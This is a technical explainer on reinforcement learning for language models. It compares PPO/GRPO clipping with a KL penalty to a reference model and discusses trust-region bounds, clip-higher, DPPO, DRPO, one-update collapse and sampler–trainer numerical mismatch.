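# Dropping the KL penalty in language-model reinforcement learning and relying on clipping alone

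## What do clipping and the KL penalty each hold a language model close to?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a procedure gives the response a numerical score called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers use it after pretraining to turn a model that predicts text into one that follows instructions or works through mathematics problems. A single oversized update can ruin the model, and a long run of updates can lead it to write odd text that happens to score well.

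Many recipes have used two restraints to keep a language model from changing too much during training. Clipping limits how far an update moves the model from the version that produced the latest batch of responses. A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from a fixed reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning began. Since 2025, many recipes for reasoning models have dropped the penalty and kept only clipping. Whether that is sound depends on which model each restraint measures distance from.

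### Policies, rewards and advantages

The usual name for the model in training is the policy, with the symbol $\pi$. Given a prompt $x$, the policy is a probability distribution over responses $y$. Because the model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, it is also a distribution over the next token given everything before it, and the probability of a whole response is a product:

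$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model case in these terms, with a single reward given after the last token.

A raw reward is hard to learn from because a score of 0.7 may be excellent on one prompt and poor on another. The optimiser therefore uses the advantage, which is how much better a response scored than expected. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), for years the standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected score. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a PPO variant popular for reasoning models, instead samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in four is correct and earns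 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others about −0.58 each.

Where the reward comes from matters for the rest of the argument. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, developers train a reward model to predict which ones people prefer, and that model's output is the reward. In training on verifiable rewards, a rule computes the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts the two with examples. A prompt asking for an explanation of opportunity cost has no definitive answer, so a person or a model has to judge the response's clarity, accuracy and helpfulness. A prompt asking for the sum of the primes below 20 has a definitive answer, 77, so a short program can extract the response's final answer and check it. For code, the program runs unit tests.

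A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised strongly against it can produce responses that it overrates. Checking a response against a known correct answer, such as 77, leaves much less room for that. Lambert describes models as robust to over-optimisation in these checkable domains. That seems right for numerical answers but less certain for a handful of unit tests. Training on checkable problems can still use a learned reward model. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO on mathematics problems and scored the responses with one.

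### KL divergence and its two directions

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i} P(i) \log \frac{P(i)}{Q(i)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. It is an average of log-ratios weighted by the first distribution, so swapping the two can change the result.

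Suppose that only two tokens can come next. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and after some training the policy gives them 0.5 each. With the policy on the left, using natural logarithms,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5 \log \tfrac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61$$

and with the reference model on the left,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = 0.99 \log \tfrac{0.99}{0.5} + 0.01 \log \tfrac{0.01}{0.5} \approx 0.64$$

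The 1.61 is large because the policy now produces, half the time, a token to which the reference model gave almost no probability. Putting the policy on the left penalises it heavily for producing tokens that were rare under the reference model, but much less for dropping tokens that were common. If the reference model had split its probability evenly between two tokens and the policy had come to produce only one of them, the divergence in this direction would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while in the opposite direction it would be infinite.

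Total variation is a simpler measure. It is half the summed absolute difference between the two distributions, which equals the share of probability that has moved. In the example it is 0.49 whichever distribution comes first.

### The old policy and the trust region

Training involves three versions of the model. The current policy, $\pi_\theta$, has the weights $\theta$ that the optimiser is changing. The old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generated the current batch of responses. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the copy that the KL penalty measures distance from. In Shao and colleagues' GRPO procedure, the training code copies the current policy into $\pi_{\text{old}}$ before every batch, while $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed for many batches. Lambert notes that the reference is usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from, though it can also be an earlier checkpoint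 from the reinforcement learning.

The old policy matters because generating responses is slow, and developers would like to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the batch is slightly out of date, since the policy that wrote it no longer exists. The remedy is to weight each token by the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

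which starts at 1 and moves away from it as the policy changes. The average of $\rho_t \hat A_t$, where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, then stands in for the quantity that the developers care about, the expected reward of the new policy.

The stand-in is only good nearby. It allows for the changed probability of each token but not for the changed contexts in which later tokens appear. If the policy has become more likely to open a proof by splitting it into cases, a batch from the old policy still contains mostly proofs that opened some other way. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, put a bound on the resulting error. With $\eta$ for true expected reward and $L$ for the stand-in, they proved that

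$$\eta(\pi_\theta) \;\ge\; L_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(\pi_\theta) - C \max_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4 A_{\max} \gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $s$ ranges over contexts, $A_{\max}$ is the largest absolute advantage and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The two sides are equal when the policy has not moved. So any update that raises the right-hand side must also raise the true expected reward, and the neighbourhood where this reasoning holds is the trust region.

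Taken literally, the bound permits only tiny steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and advantages no larger than 1, $C$ comes to 39,600. The practical algorithm, TRPO, therefore replaces the penalty with a constraint and the worst case over contexts with an average:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t(\theta)\, \hat A_t\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

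This theory does not fully apply to language models, because their training normally uses no discount, and at $\gamma = 1$ the constant $C$ is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a replacement in which the error term is $2 R_{\max} T(T-1)$ times the squared worst-case total variation, for responses of at most $T$ tokens and rewards of size at most $R_{\max}$. At 1,000 tokens, that term exceeds $R_{\max}$ once about 0.07% of the probability has moved in a single context. Their other version, which uses the average variation, is tighter for long responses. The theory is better read as a reason to keep steps small than as a guarantee that applies to any working recipe.

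Both bounds compare the new policy with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and neither includes a reference model. They also concern expected reward as measured, so if a flawed reward model supplies the scores, a perfect trust-region method would steadily improve those flawed scores.

### Clipping

TRPO needs second-order calculations that are awkward for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the constraint with a change to the objective that takes a few lines of code:

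$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_t\big)\Big]$$

The clip function leaves $\rho_t$ unchanged if it is inside the interval and otherwise replaces it with the nearest endpoint. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2. The effect on a sampled token depends on the sign of its advantage and whether its ratio is outside the interval, so there are four cases.

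| | Ratio inside 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio outside |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage positive | Ordinary gradient: the token becomes more likely | Above 1.2, no gradient. Below 0.8, ordinary gradient: the token becomes more likely |
| Advantage negative | Ordinary gradient: the token becomes less likely | Below 0.8, no gradient. Above 1.2, ordinary gradient: the token becomes less likely |

Taking the minimum makes the right-hand column asymmetric. When the advantage is +1 and the ratio is 1.5, the two candidates are 1.5 and 1.2. The minimum is 1.2, and raising the ratio further doesn't increase it, so the gradient is zero. At a ratio of 0.5, the candidates are 0.5 and 0.8. The minimum is 0.5, which still increases with the ratio, so the gradient remains. Clipping therefore removes a token's gradient only when its probability has already moved far enough in the direction its advantage favours, and still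 lets the gradient correct a probability that has moved the wrong way.

Qi and colleagues relate clipping to a real trust region. The total variation distance between the old and new policies in a given context is half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens drawn from the old policy. Clipping uses $|\rho_t - 1|$ for only the one token that was drawn, so it relies on a single-sample estimate of the distance, which they argue is crude for large vocabularies. Clipping also only removes the incentive to push the ratio further out of range, whereas TRPO imposes a limit, so nothing in the clipping formula forbids a ratio of 3.

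### What clipping replaced in 2017

The PPO paper contains the original contest between clipping and a KL penalty. In the penalised version Schulman and colleagues maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t \hat A_t - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big]$$

either with a fixed coefficient $\beta$ or with an adaptive one. The adaptive rule measures the divergence after each policy update. It halves $\beta$ if the divergence came out below two-thirds of a target, and doubles $\beta$ if it came out above one and a half times the target.

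"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tests every variant on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds per task and a million time steps per run. It then rescales the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result on each task gets 1.

| Restraint | Settings | Average score over 21 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | −0.39 |
| Clipping | $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.70 |
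| Adaptive KL penalty | target = 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 | 0.68, 0.74, 0.71 |
| Fixed KL penalty | $\beta$ = 0.3, 1, 3, 10 | 0.62, 0.71, 0.72, 0.69 |

Scores are far higher with some restraint than with none, although the score without restraint is negative only because of one task, a running robot called half cheetah. The gap between clipping and the penalties is modest. The best clipping setting beats the best penalty by 0.08, but the worst clipping setting scores below the best setting of either penalty. With three seeds per task, the safest reading is that clipping did at least as well as the penalties and didn't require tuning $\beta$.

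The KL penalty in that comparison measured distance to $\pi_{\text{old}}$. OpenAI's announcement of PPO likewise described the earlier KL variant as a control on how much the policy changes at each iteration. These experiments had no reference model, and one would hardly have been useful, since the policies were small networks that began by acting at random and had no earlier abilities to preserve. So the claim that clipping can replace a KL penalty originally meant that it can replace another way of limiting how far the policy moves in each iteration.

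*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) tightens that equivalence. It shows that a KL penalty between successive policies reproduces the gradient of the clipped objective exactly if the penalty's coefficient varies by sample with the ratio and the advantage. This coefficient is a step function that jumps at the edge of the clipping interval. The two losses gave indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks. On this account, clipping is already a kind of KL penalty that keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{old}}$.

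### The penalty to the reference model

The KL penalty that recipes for language models have been dropping is a different term with a different history. Shao and colleagues, who credit the 2022 work on InstructGPT, describe it as the standard remedy for over-optimisation of the reward model. In its older form it sits inside the reward. For each token $o_t$ of a response to a question $q$, the training code computes

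$$R_t = R_\varphi(q, o_{\le t}) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})}$$

where $R_\varphi$ is the reward model's score. Return to the two tokens, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 under the reference model and 0.5 each under the policy, and let $\beta$ be 0.04. Each time the policy produces the rare token it loses $0.04 \times 3.91$, or about 0.156 of reward. Each time it produces the common token it gains about 0.027, because the reference model liked that token even better than the policy does. The average charge is 0.065, which is $\beta$ times the 1.61 from before. The log-ratio of a single token can thus have either sign, and only its average over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence.

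GRPO moves the penalty out of the reward and into the loss. Its full objective, for a group of $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$ that the old policy wrote to one question, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \frac{1}{G\,|o_i|} \Big\{ \min\big(\rho_{i,t} \hat A_{i,t},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, \hat A_{i,t}\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big] \Big\}\right]$$

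$$\text{with} \quad \rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

This formula contains both restraints. The old policy appears in the denominator of $\rho_{i,t}$, so everything inside the minimum is relative to $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reference model appears only in the last term. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes that term, so the objective no longer depends on the model that training started from.

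For the divergence itself, Shao and colleagues use a per-token estimate that can never be negative:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid q, o_{i,<t})} - 1$$

It gives 0.30 for the common token and 2.93 for the rare one, which again average to 1.61. The stated reason for moving the penalty from the reward to the loss was to avoid complicating the calculation of advantages. When the penalty is part of the reward, the advantages are calculated from both the score and the penalty. Putting it in the loss applies it directly to the policy, so the advantages reflect the reward alone.

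TRPO's constraint, which clipping is based on, and the reference penalty also use KL divergence in opposite directions. TRPO puts the old policy on the left, while the reference penalty puts the current policy there, which heavily penalizes the current policy for producing text the reference model would almost never write.

The relative effect of clipping and the KL penalty varies between recipes. In the run that introduced GRPO, Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made a single update per batch. With a single update, the ratio is exactly 1 when the optimiser computes the gradient, so clipping had no effect and only the KL penalty constrained the model.

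### A limit on each step and a limit on the distance

Lambert calls the combination "double regularization". Clipping limits the size of each step, and the KL penalty discourages distance from the starting model. On the first batch of a run, both hold the policy close to the same network, because the current policy, the old policy and the reference model are identical. After that, the old policy and the reference model differ. If a policy has moved far from the reference model over thousands of batches and then settled, its ratios stay close to 1 and clipping has no effect, but the KL penalty still applies in full on every token. If a policy that has drifted moves most of the way back to the reference model within one batch, the KL penalty falls, and clipping limits the change.

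The KL penalty and clipping differ in how they restrain the policy, as well as in what they hold it close to. Under the KL penalty, the policy can move any distance from the reference model if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The best trade-off between the two has an exact solution in which the reference model appears explicitly. Clipping removes the incentive to move further within the current batch, without penalizing distance itself, and starts afresh from the updated policy in the next batch.

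Dropping the penalty and relying on clipping therefore assumes that limiting each step can replace limiting the total distance. Whether it can depends on what the penalty was for. If it was meant to keep training stable, limiting each step is a plausible substitute, and the 2017 scores are some evidence for it. If it was meant to keep the policy among the kinds of text on which a learned reward model can be trusted, or to preserve abilities that the reward does not measure, the clipped objective has no term for either. Any protection would have to come from somewhere else in the training.

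## How much does clipping restrain a model, within one update and over a whole run?

Without the KL penalty, clipping is the only restraint left, and it limits each update less tightly than the interval from 0.8 to 1.2 suggests. Clipping depends on the probability ratio of one sampled token, which can be a poor guide to how much probability an update moves, and it has no effect when a recipe makes a single update per batch. It also sets no limit on how far the model can move over a whole run. How much this matters for stability became less clear during 2026, because part of the instability that clipping seemed to prevent appears to come from small differences between the probabilities that the sampling and training software compute for the same model.

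### Ratios and amounts of probability

Qi and colleagues show how a ratio can mislead by comparing a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 with a dominant token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

| Change in the token's probability | Ratio | Probability moved | Under limits of 0.8 and 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 to 0.01 | 100 | 0.0099 | Outside: no gradient for a further rise |
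| 0.99 to 0.80 | 0.808 | 0.19 | Inside: the gradient can push it lower still |

The fall moves about 19 times as much probability as the rise, yet only the rise triggers clipping.

The discrepancy arises because a single draw gives a very noisy estimate of total variation. Suppose the rare token takes its extra probability proportionally from all the others, so that the total variation is 0.0099. The old policy produces the rare token in one visit out of 10,000 to that context, and half of $|\rho_t - 1|$ is then 49.5. On every other visit it is about 0.005. The average over many visits is correct, but clipping acts on each draw separately. Low-probability tokens are commonly drawn in practice. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, found that 7.8% of the tokens sampled from one 30-billion-parameter model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

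Yu and colleagues had noticed the effect on rare tokens in 2025, when they built DAPO, an open recipe for reasoning models that also dropped the KL penalty. With an upper limit of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to only 0.012 before its gradient disappears. For a token at 0.9, the ceiling is 1.08, which has no effect because probabilities can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely continuations while letting likely ones become near certain, which makes the model's responses less varied. To counter this, DAPO raised the upper limit to 1.28 and kept the lower one at 0.8, which moves the ceiling for the token at 0.01 from 0.012 to 0.0128. Many later recipes copied this change under the name "clip-higher".

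Qi and colleagues tested whether the upper limit matters more than the lower one. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on DAPO's mathematics problems with limits of 0.8 and 1.28, and then removed one or both limits for tokens below a chosen probability. Removing both limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made the training reward rise substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit kept the model's choices varied but sped up the rise only a little. Removing only the lower limit made the reward rise much faster at first, but the next-token distribution then became too concentrated and the reward fell. So DAPO seems to address a real problem by raising the less important limit, at least in a model of this size.

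Qi and colleagues also listed the tokens that clipping affected most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. The lists include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", and the researchers conclude that clipping interferes with tokens that are important for reasoning. The lists don't establish this, because they rank tokens by raw count and also include "the", "of" and the comma. Without knowing how often each token occurs in the responses overall, readers can't tell whether clipping affects "Wait" disproportionately often.

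Rounding can also distort the clipping interval. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing the ratio. A token with a probability of about 0.01 has a log-probability of about −4.6, and in the bfloat16 format, neighbouring values of that size are 1/32 apart, so the computed ratio can change only in jumps of roughly 3%. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rounding acts like a lower limit that is looser than the upper one, and makes the model's choices less varied. DAPO's change was meant to do the opposite. Keeping the outputs in full precision avoids the rounding problem.

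### What happens beyond the limit

A token's ratio can keep moving further out after clipping has zeroed its gradient, because all tokens share the same weights and updates for other tokens can move it. Momentum from earlier steps, which optimisers such as Adam keep, can have the same effect. The first update on each batch happens while every ratio is still 1, so clipping cannot shrink it, however large it is.

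Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2020, before language models became the main use of PPO, that clipping does not strictly bound the ratio or enforce a well-defined limit on divergence. Yao and colleagues describe how Wang's algorithm, Truly PPO, added a "rollback" to address this. When the KL divergence from the old policy grows too large, the objective starts to fall as the ratio moves further from 1, so the gradient pushes the ratio back.

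Standard clipping corrects the policy in only one case: it keeps a token's gradient when the token's probability has moved against its advantage. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) compares this with a two-sided rule that zeroes the gradient of any token outside the interval, whatever its advantage. With the same limits, the two-sided rule restrains the policy less, because it discards the gradients that would have brought ratios back. But if the advantage stays positive for a token whose probability has already risen too far, nothing in the standard clipped objective pushes that probability back down.

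### The effect of response length

Clipping applies the same interval to every token's probability ratio, however long the response is, so small changes to each token can compound into a large change in the probability of the whole response. If an update makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1% more likely, the response becomes about 21,000 times more likely, even though every ratio is still well inside the interval.

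Qi and colleagues' bound for finite responses shows how much stricter a guarantee would have to be. With $D_{\max}$ for the worst-case total variation, it is

$$\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L' - 2 R_{\max}\, T(T-1)\, D_{\max}^2, \qquad L' = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y) \sum_{t} (\rho_t - 1)\Big]$$

The average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ in a context is twice the total variation there, so $L'$ cannot exceed $2 R_{\max} T D_{\max}$. The right-hand side can therefore be positive only if

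$$D_{\max} < \frac{1}{T-1}$$

The allowed shift is thus inversely proportional to length. No context may shift by more than 0.1% at 1,000 tokens, or 0.006% at 16,384 tokens, the maximum length in Qi and colleagues' largest runs. A clipping rule that lets a dominant token lose 20% of its probability is thousands of times looser than the 0.006% limit.

Their second bound replaces the worst context with a sum over the response:

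$$\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L' - 4 R_{\max}\, \bar D, \qquad \bar D = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s_t), \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

If every token moves by the same amount, this error grows linearly with length, while the other grows quadratically. Qi and colleagues use this bound to justify limiting each token's divergence, but the justification is weak. By the same reasoning as before, $L'$ is at most $2 R_{\max} \bar D$, which is half of what the bound subtracts, so the right-hand side is never positive. The bound can therefore limit the damage from an update but can't guarantee an improvement. The case for any practical step limit has to come from experiments.

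### Limiting the probability that moves

The method that Qi and colleagues propose, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimisation), keeps the structure of clipping and changes what it measures. It removes a token's gradient when two conditions hold:

$$\hat A_t\,(\rho_t - 1) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad D_t > \delta$$

The first condition means the update would push the token's probability further in the direction it has already moved. In the second, $D_t$ estimates the divergence between the old and current distributions. Computing the exact divergence over a vocabulary of 100,000 or more tokens takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats the sampled token as one outcome and all other tokens as a second. The total variation is then the change in the sampled token's probability, $|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|$. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally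 well.

With a total-variation threshold of 0.15, DPPO lets the rare token's probability rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 and blocks any further push on the dominant token once its probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80. But most of the large experiments used a total-variation threshold of 0.2, which permits the fall of 0.19. The version that uses KL divergence, with a threshold of 0.05, does block a further push after that fall, because the two-outcome divergence is about 0.18.

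Qi and colleagues first tested whether training needs a step limit when the learning rate is as low as 10⁻⁶. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should reach nearly 100%. Each round used 64 problems, eight responses to each, and four gradient updates. Two methods with no step limit collapsed, while DPPO, which has one, reached almost full reward.

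They then looked for the smallest restriction that would keep the simplest unlimited method from collapsing. It was enough to block an update whenever the response had a negative advantage and the token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, but a threshold of 0.8 was not enough. At most 0.5% of updates met the condition, so a very small number of harsh penalties on likely tokens seems to have caused the collapse. But a token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 must have a ratio of 0.5 or less, so ordinary clipping with the same old-policy probabilities would block all of those updates too. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having a step limit, but little evidence on whether DPPO's limit is better than clipping.

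The evidence for that comes from five larger training set-ups, which used about 13,000 mathematics problems and models of 8 and 30 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues tracked scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with the raised upper clipping limit and finished with higher scores in all five. GRPO collapsed in one set-up, where the model had already been trained for reasoning. CISPO, which caps the importance weight but keeps every token's gradient, failed completely in another.

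DPPO still only switches gradients off. Yao and colleagues, whose team includes two of DPPO's lead authors, replaced the switch with a sliding weight in DRPO (divergence regularised policy optimisation). It multiplies each token's gradient by

$$w_t = 1 - \mathrm{sign}\big(\hat A_t(\rho_t - 1)\big)\, \frac{|\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{old}}|}{\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.15$, a token whose probability is moving in the direction its advantage favours has half its gradient after a shift of 0.075 and none at 0.15. At 0.19 the weight is about −0.27, so the gradient reverses and pulls the probability back towards its value under the old policy. This is the rollback idea again, but based on how far the probability has moved.

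In six settings that differed in model and numerical precision, DRPO matched or beat the best of the alternatives, which included GRPO, DPPO and an objective with no step limit. That last objective did well in some settings but lost accuracy in three. On a 4-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell from 0.25 to 0.17. In the lowest-precision setting, DPPO did about as well as DRPO, but only with its threshold raised from 0.15 to 0.6.

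The reported threshold makes it hard to read these results as support for the pull back. Yao and colleagues give the threshold in their runs as $\delta = 12.5$. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the formula would keep every weight between 0.92 and 1.08, and no gradient would reverse. A change of at most 8% in each token's gradient seems too small to explain the clear gap between DRPO and the unlimited objective. Perhaps the code uses 12.5 as a multiplier, which would put the boundary at 0.08, but Yao and colleagues don't say so. The scores may well be correct, but the explanation for them is unsettled.

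### One update per batch

Clipping has no effect in fully on-policy training, where each batch of fresh samples is used for exactly one update. The run that introduced GRPO was trained this way. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a report on training a perception model, notes that clipping has no effect in its set-up either.

In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that this did harm, even though the samples came from the policy that the optimiser was about to change and so were not stale. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a task in which the model must reach a target by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight responses to each. The standard runs split the batch into two halves and made an update on each, while the fully on-policy runs made one update on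 the whole batch. $\beta$ was zero except where the table shows a penalty.

| Objective | Updates per batch | Restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | Clipping | Stable |
| GRPO | 2 | None | Unstable within 300 steps |
| Dr. GRPO | 2 | None | Stable for 300 steps |
| GPG-style | 2 | None | Collapse after 120 to 180 steps |
| GPG-style | 2 | Strong KL penalty | Stable |
| GRPO | 1 | Clipping, with no effect | Collapse within 800 steps |
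| GRPO | 1 | The same, plus a KL penalty of 0.001 | Collapse near step 900 |
| GRPO | 8 or 16 | Clipping | Stable for 400 and 800 steps |

The one-update run improved at first, then its reward collapsed and its KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply. A mathematics run with a different 1.5-billion-parameter model also deteriorated sharply late in training. So the setting with the freshest data failed, while GRPO stayed stable with 16 updates per batch. Its final reward was lower with 16 updates than with eight (0.66 against 0.72).

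Clipping clearly helps keep the two-update GRPO runs stable. The ratio also serves as the importance weight that corrects for stale samples, and Zhang and colleagues tested the two roles separately. Setting the weight to 1 while keeping the clipping made almost no difference to stability, but training became unstable when they kept the weight and removed the clipping. Setting the weight to 1 also made almost no difference in DAPO and two other GRPO variants. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* likewise reports that importance weights were inessential in its tests.

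Dr. GRPO is the exception to the finding about clipping. It subtracts the group's average reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. After 300 steps, its reward was 0.74 with clipping and 0.73 without. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to smaller updates. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 under Dr. GRPO and about 2.65 under GRPO. If half are correct, the figures are 0.5 and 1. But the runs used a version of Adam, which largely cancels a change in overall gradient scale, as Zhang and colleagues observe in another context. The difference in relative weighting would remain, because GRPO gives lopsided groups about one and a half times as much influence, relative to evenly split ones, as Dr. GRPO does. Either way, the need for clipping depends on how the recipe calculates advantages, and 300 steps may be too short to show a slow failure, since the one-update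 collapse also came later than that.

The results for the KL penalty are also mixed. A coefficient of 0.001 at most delayed the one-update collapse. Zhang and colleagues tried no other value in that setting, and 0.001 is small compared with the 0.04 that Shao and colleagues used in their one-update run. GPG, which has neither ratios nor clipping, collapsed in both of Zhang and colleagues' attempts until they added a strong enough penalty. A large enough penalty for diverging from the reference model can therefore provide some of the stability that people attribute to clipping. If a recipe drops the penalty and makes one update per batch, neither the penalty nor clipping restrains the model.

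Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement, likelihood-gated policy optimisation, that needs no ratio. It discards any response whose average token log-probability exceeds −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. This kept one-update training stable. The argument for it begins with a small change $d$ in the probability $p$ of one outcome, which costs at least

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \frac{d^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

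Shifting a token's probability by 0.005 produces about 25 times as much KL divergence at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. However, training adjusts the raw scores (logits) from which the model computes probabilities. A small change $z$ in one token's logit moves its probability by about $p(1-p)z$ and produces a KL divergence of about $p(1-p)z^2/2$, which is smallest for near-certain tokens. Zhang and colleagues reply that the Adam optimizer enlarges small gradients, which is plausible but not part of the theorem. Their better evidence is an experiment in which they discarded responses at random, at the same rate as their method. Training collapsed within 100 steps, so it matters which responses the method removes.

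### Sampling software and training software

The one-update collapse may have another cause. Developers sample responses with software designed for fast generation and compute gradients with separate software. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, explain that the sampler works through a response token by token, while the trainer evaluates it in large batches. Adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding, so the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under identical weights. Yao, Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this mismatch turns nominally on-policy training into off-policy training.

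The "old policy" probability in the ratio can therefore be either the one the sampler recorded when it produced the token or the one the trainer computes afterwards with the same weights. The Countdown experiments used the trainer's probabilities, so the ratio in the one-update runs was always exactly 1. The sampler's probabilities were slightly different, but clipping could not respond to that difference. The two-update runs had the same difference and survived, so it can't fully explain why the one-update runs failed. The experiments don't separate its effect from that of having no step limit.

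Qi and colleagues found that their stable DPPO run collapsed when they changed only how they measured divergence, using the trainer's recomputed probabilities as the reference instead of the sampler's recorded ones. A clipping method that used recomputed probabilities also collapsed. In both cases, the gap between the trainer and the sampler grew during training. Using the recorded probabilities also saves a calculation that they put at about 25% of training cost.

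With recorded probabilities, rounding differences between the sampler and trainer also affect clipping, which can cause problems too. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) relays a report by the company Fireworks on training GLM-5.2. With a KL divergence of about 0.013 between sampler and trainer, clipping discarded roughly 45% of the tokens, and the reward collapsed around step 20. When the two programs matched bit for bit, clipping discarded nothing and the run stayed stable. In the failed run, clipping was responding largely to differences between the programs rather than to how much the model had changed through learning.

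Removing the disagreement between sampler and trainer has become practical. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the two matched bit for bit. By late 2026 the technique worked on much larger models, and Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* that it slowed sampling by 8.7% on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The strongest evidence so far that training can do without clipping comes from REINFORCE Zero, a method from NVIDIA Research and the company Inferact that weights each token by its ratio and never clips. It is meant for asynchronous training, in which the sampler keeps generating while the trainer updates the model, so the responses always come from older versions of the model. Shen and colleagues divide the gap between sampler and trainer into two parts. Importance weights correct for the part due to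 the model's age, which changes smoothly, but they don't remove the part due to different numerical routines, which fluctuates. Once the routines agreed, unclipped training ran stably for 20,000 updates. The model still learned when the responses came from a version 64 versions old.

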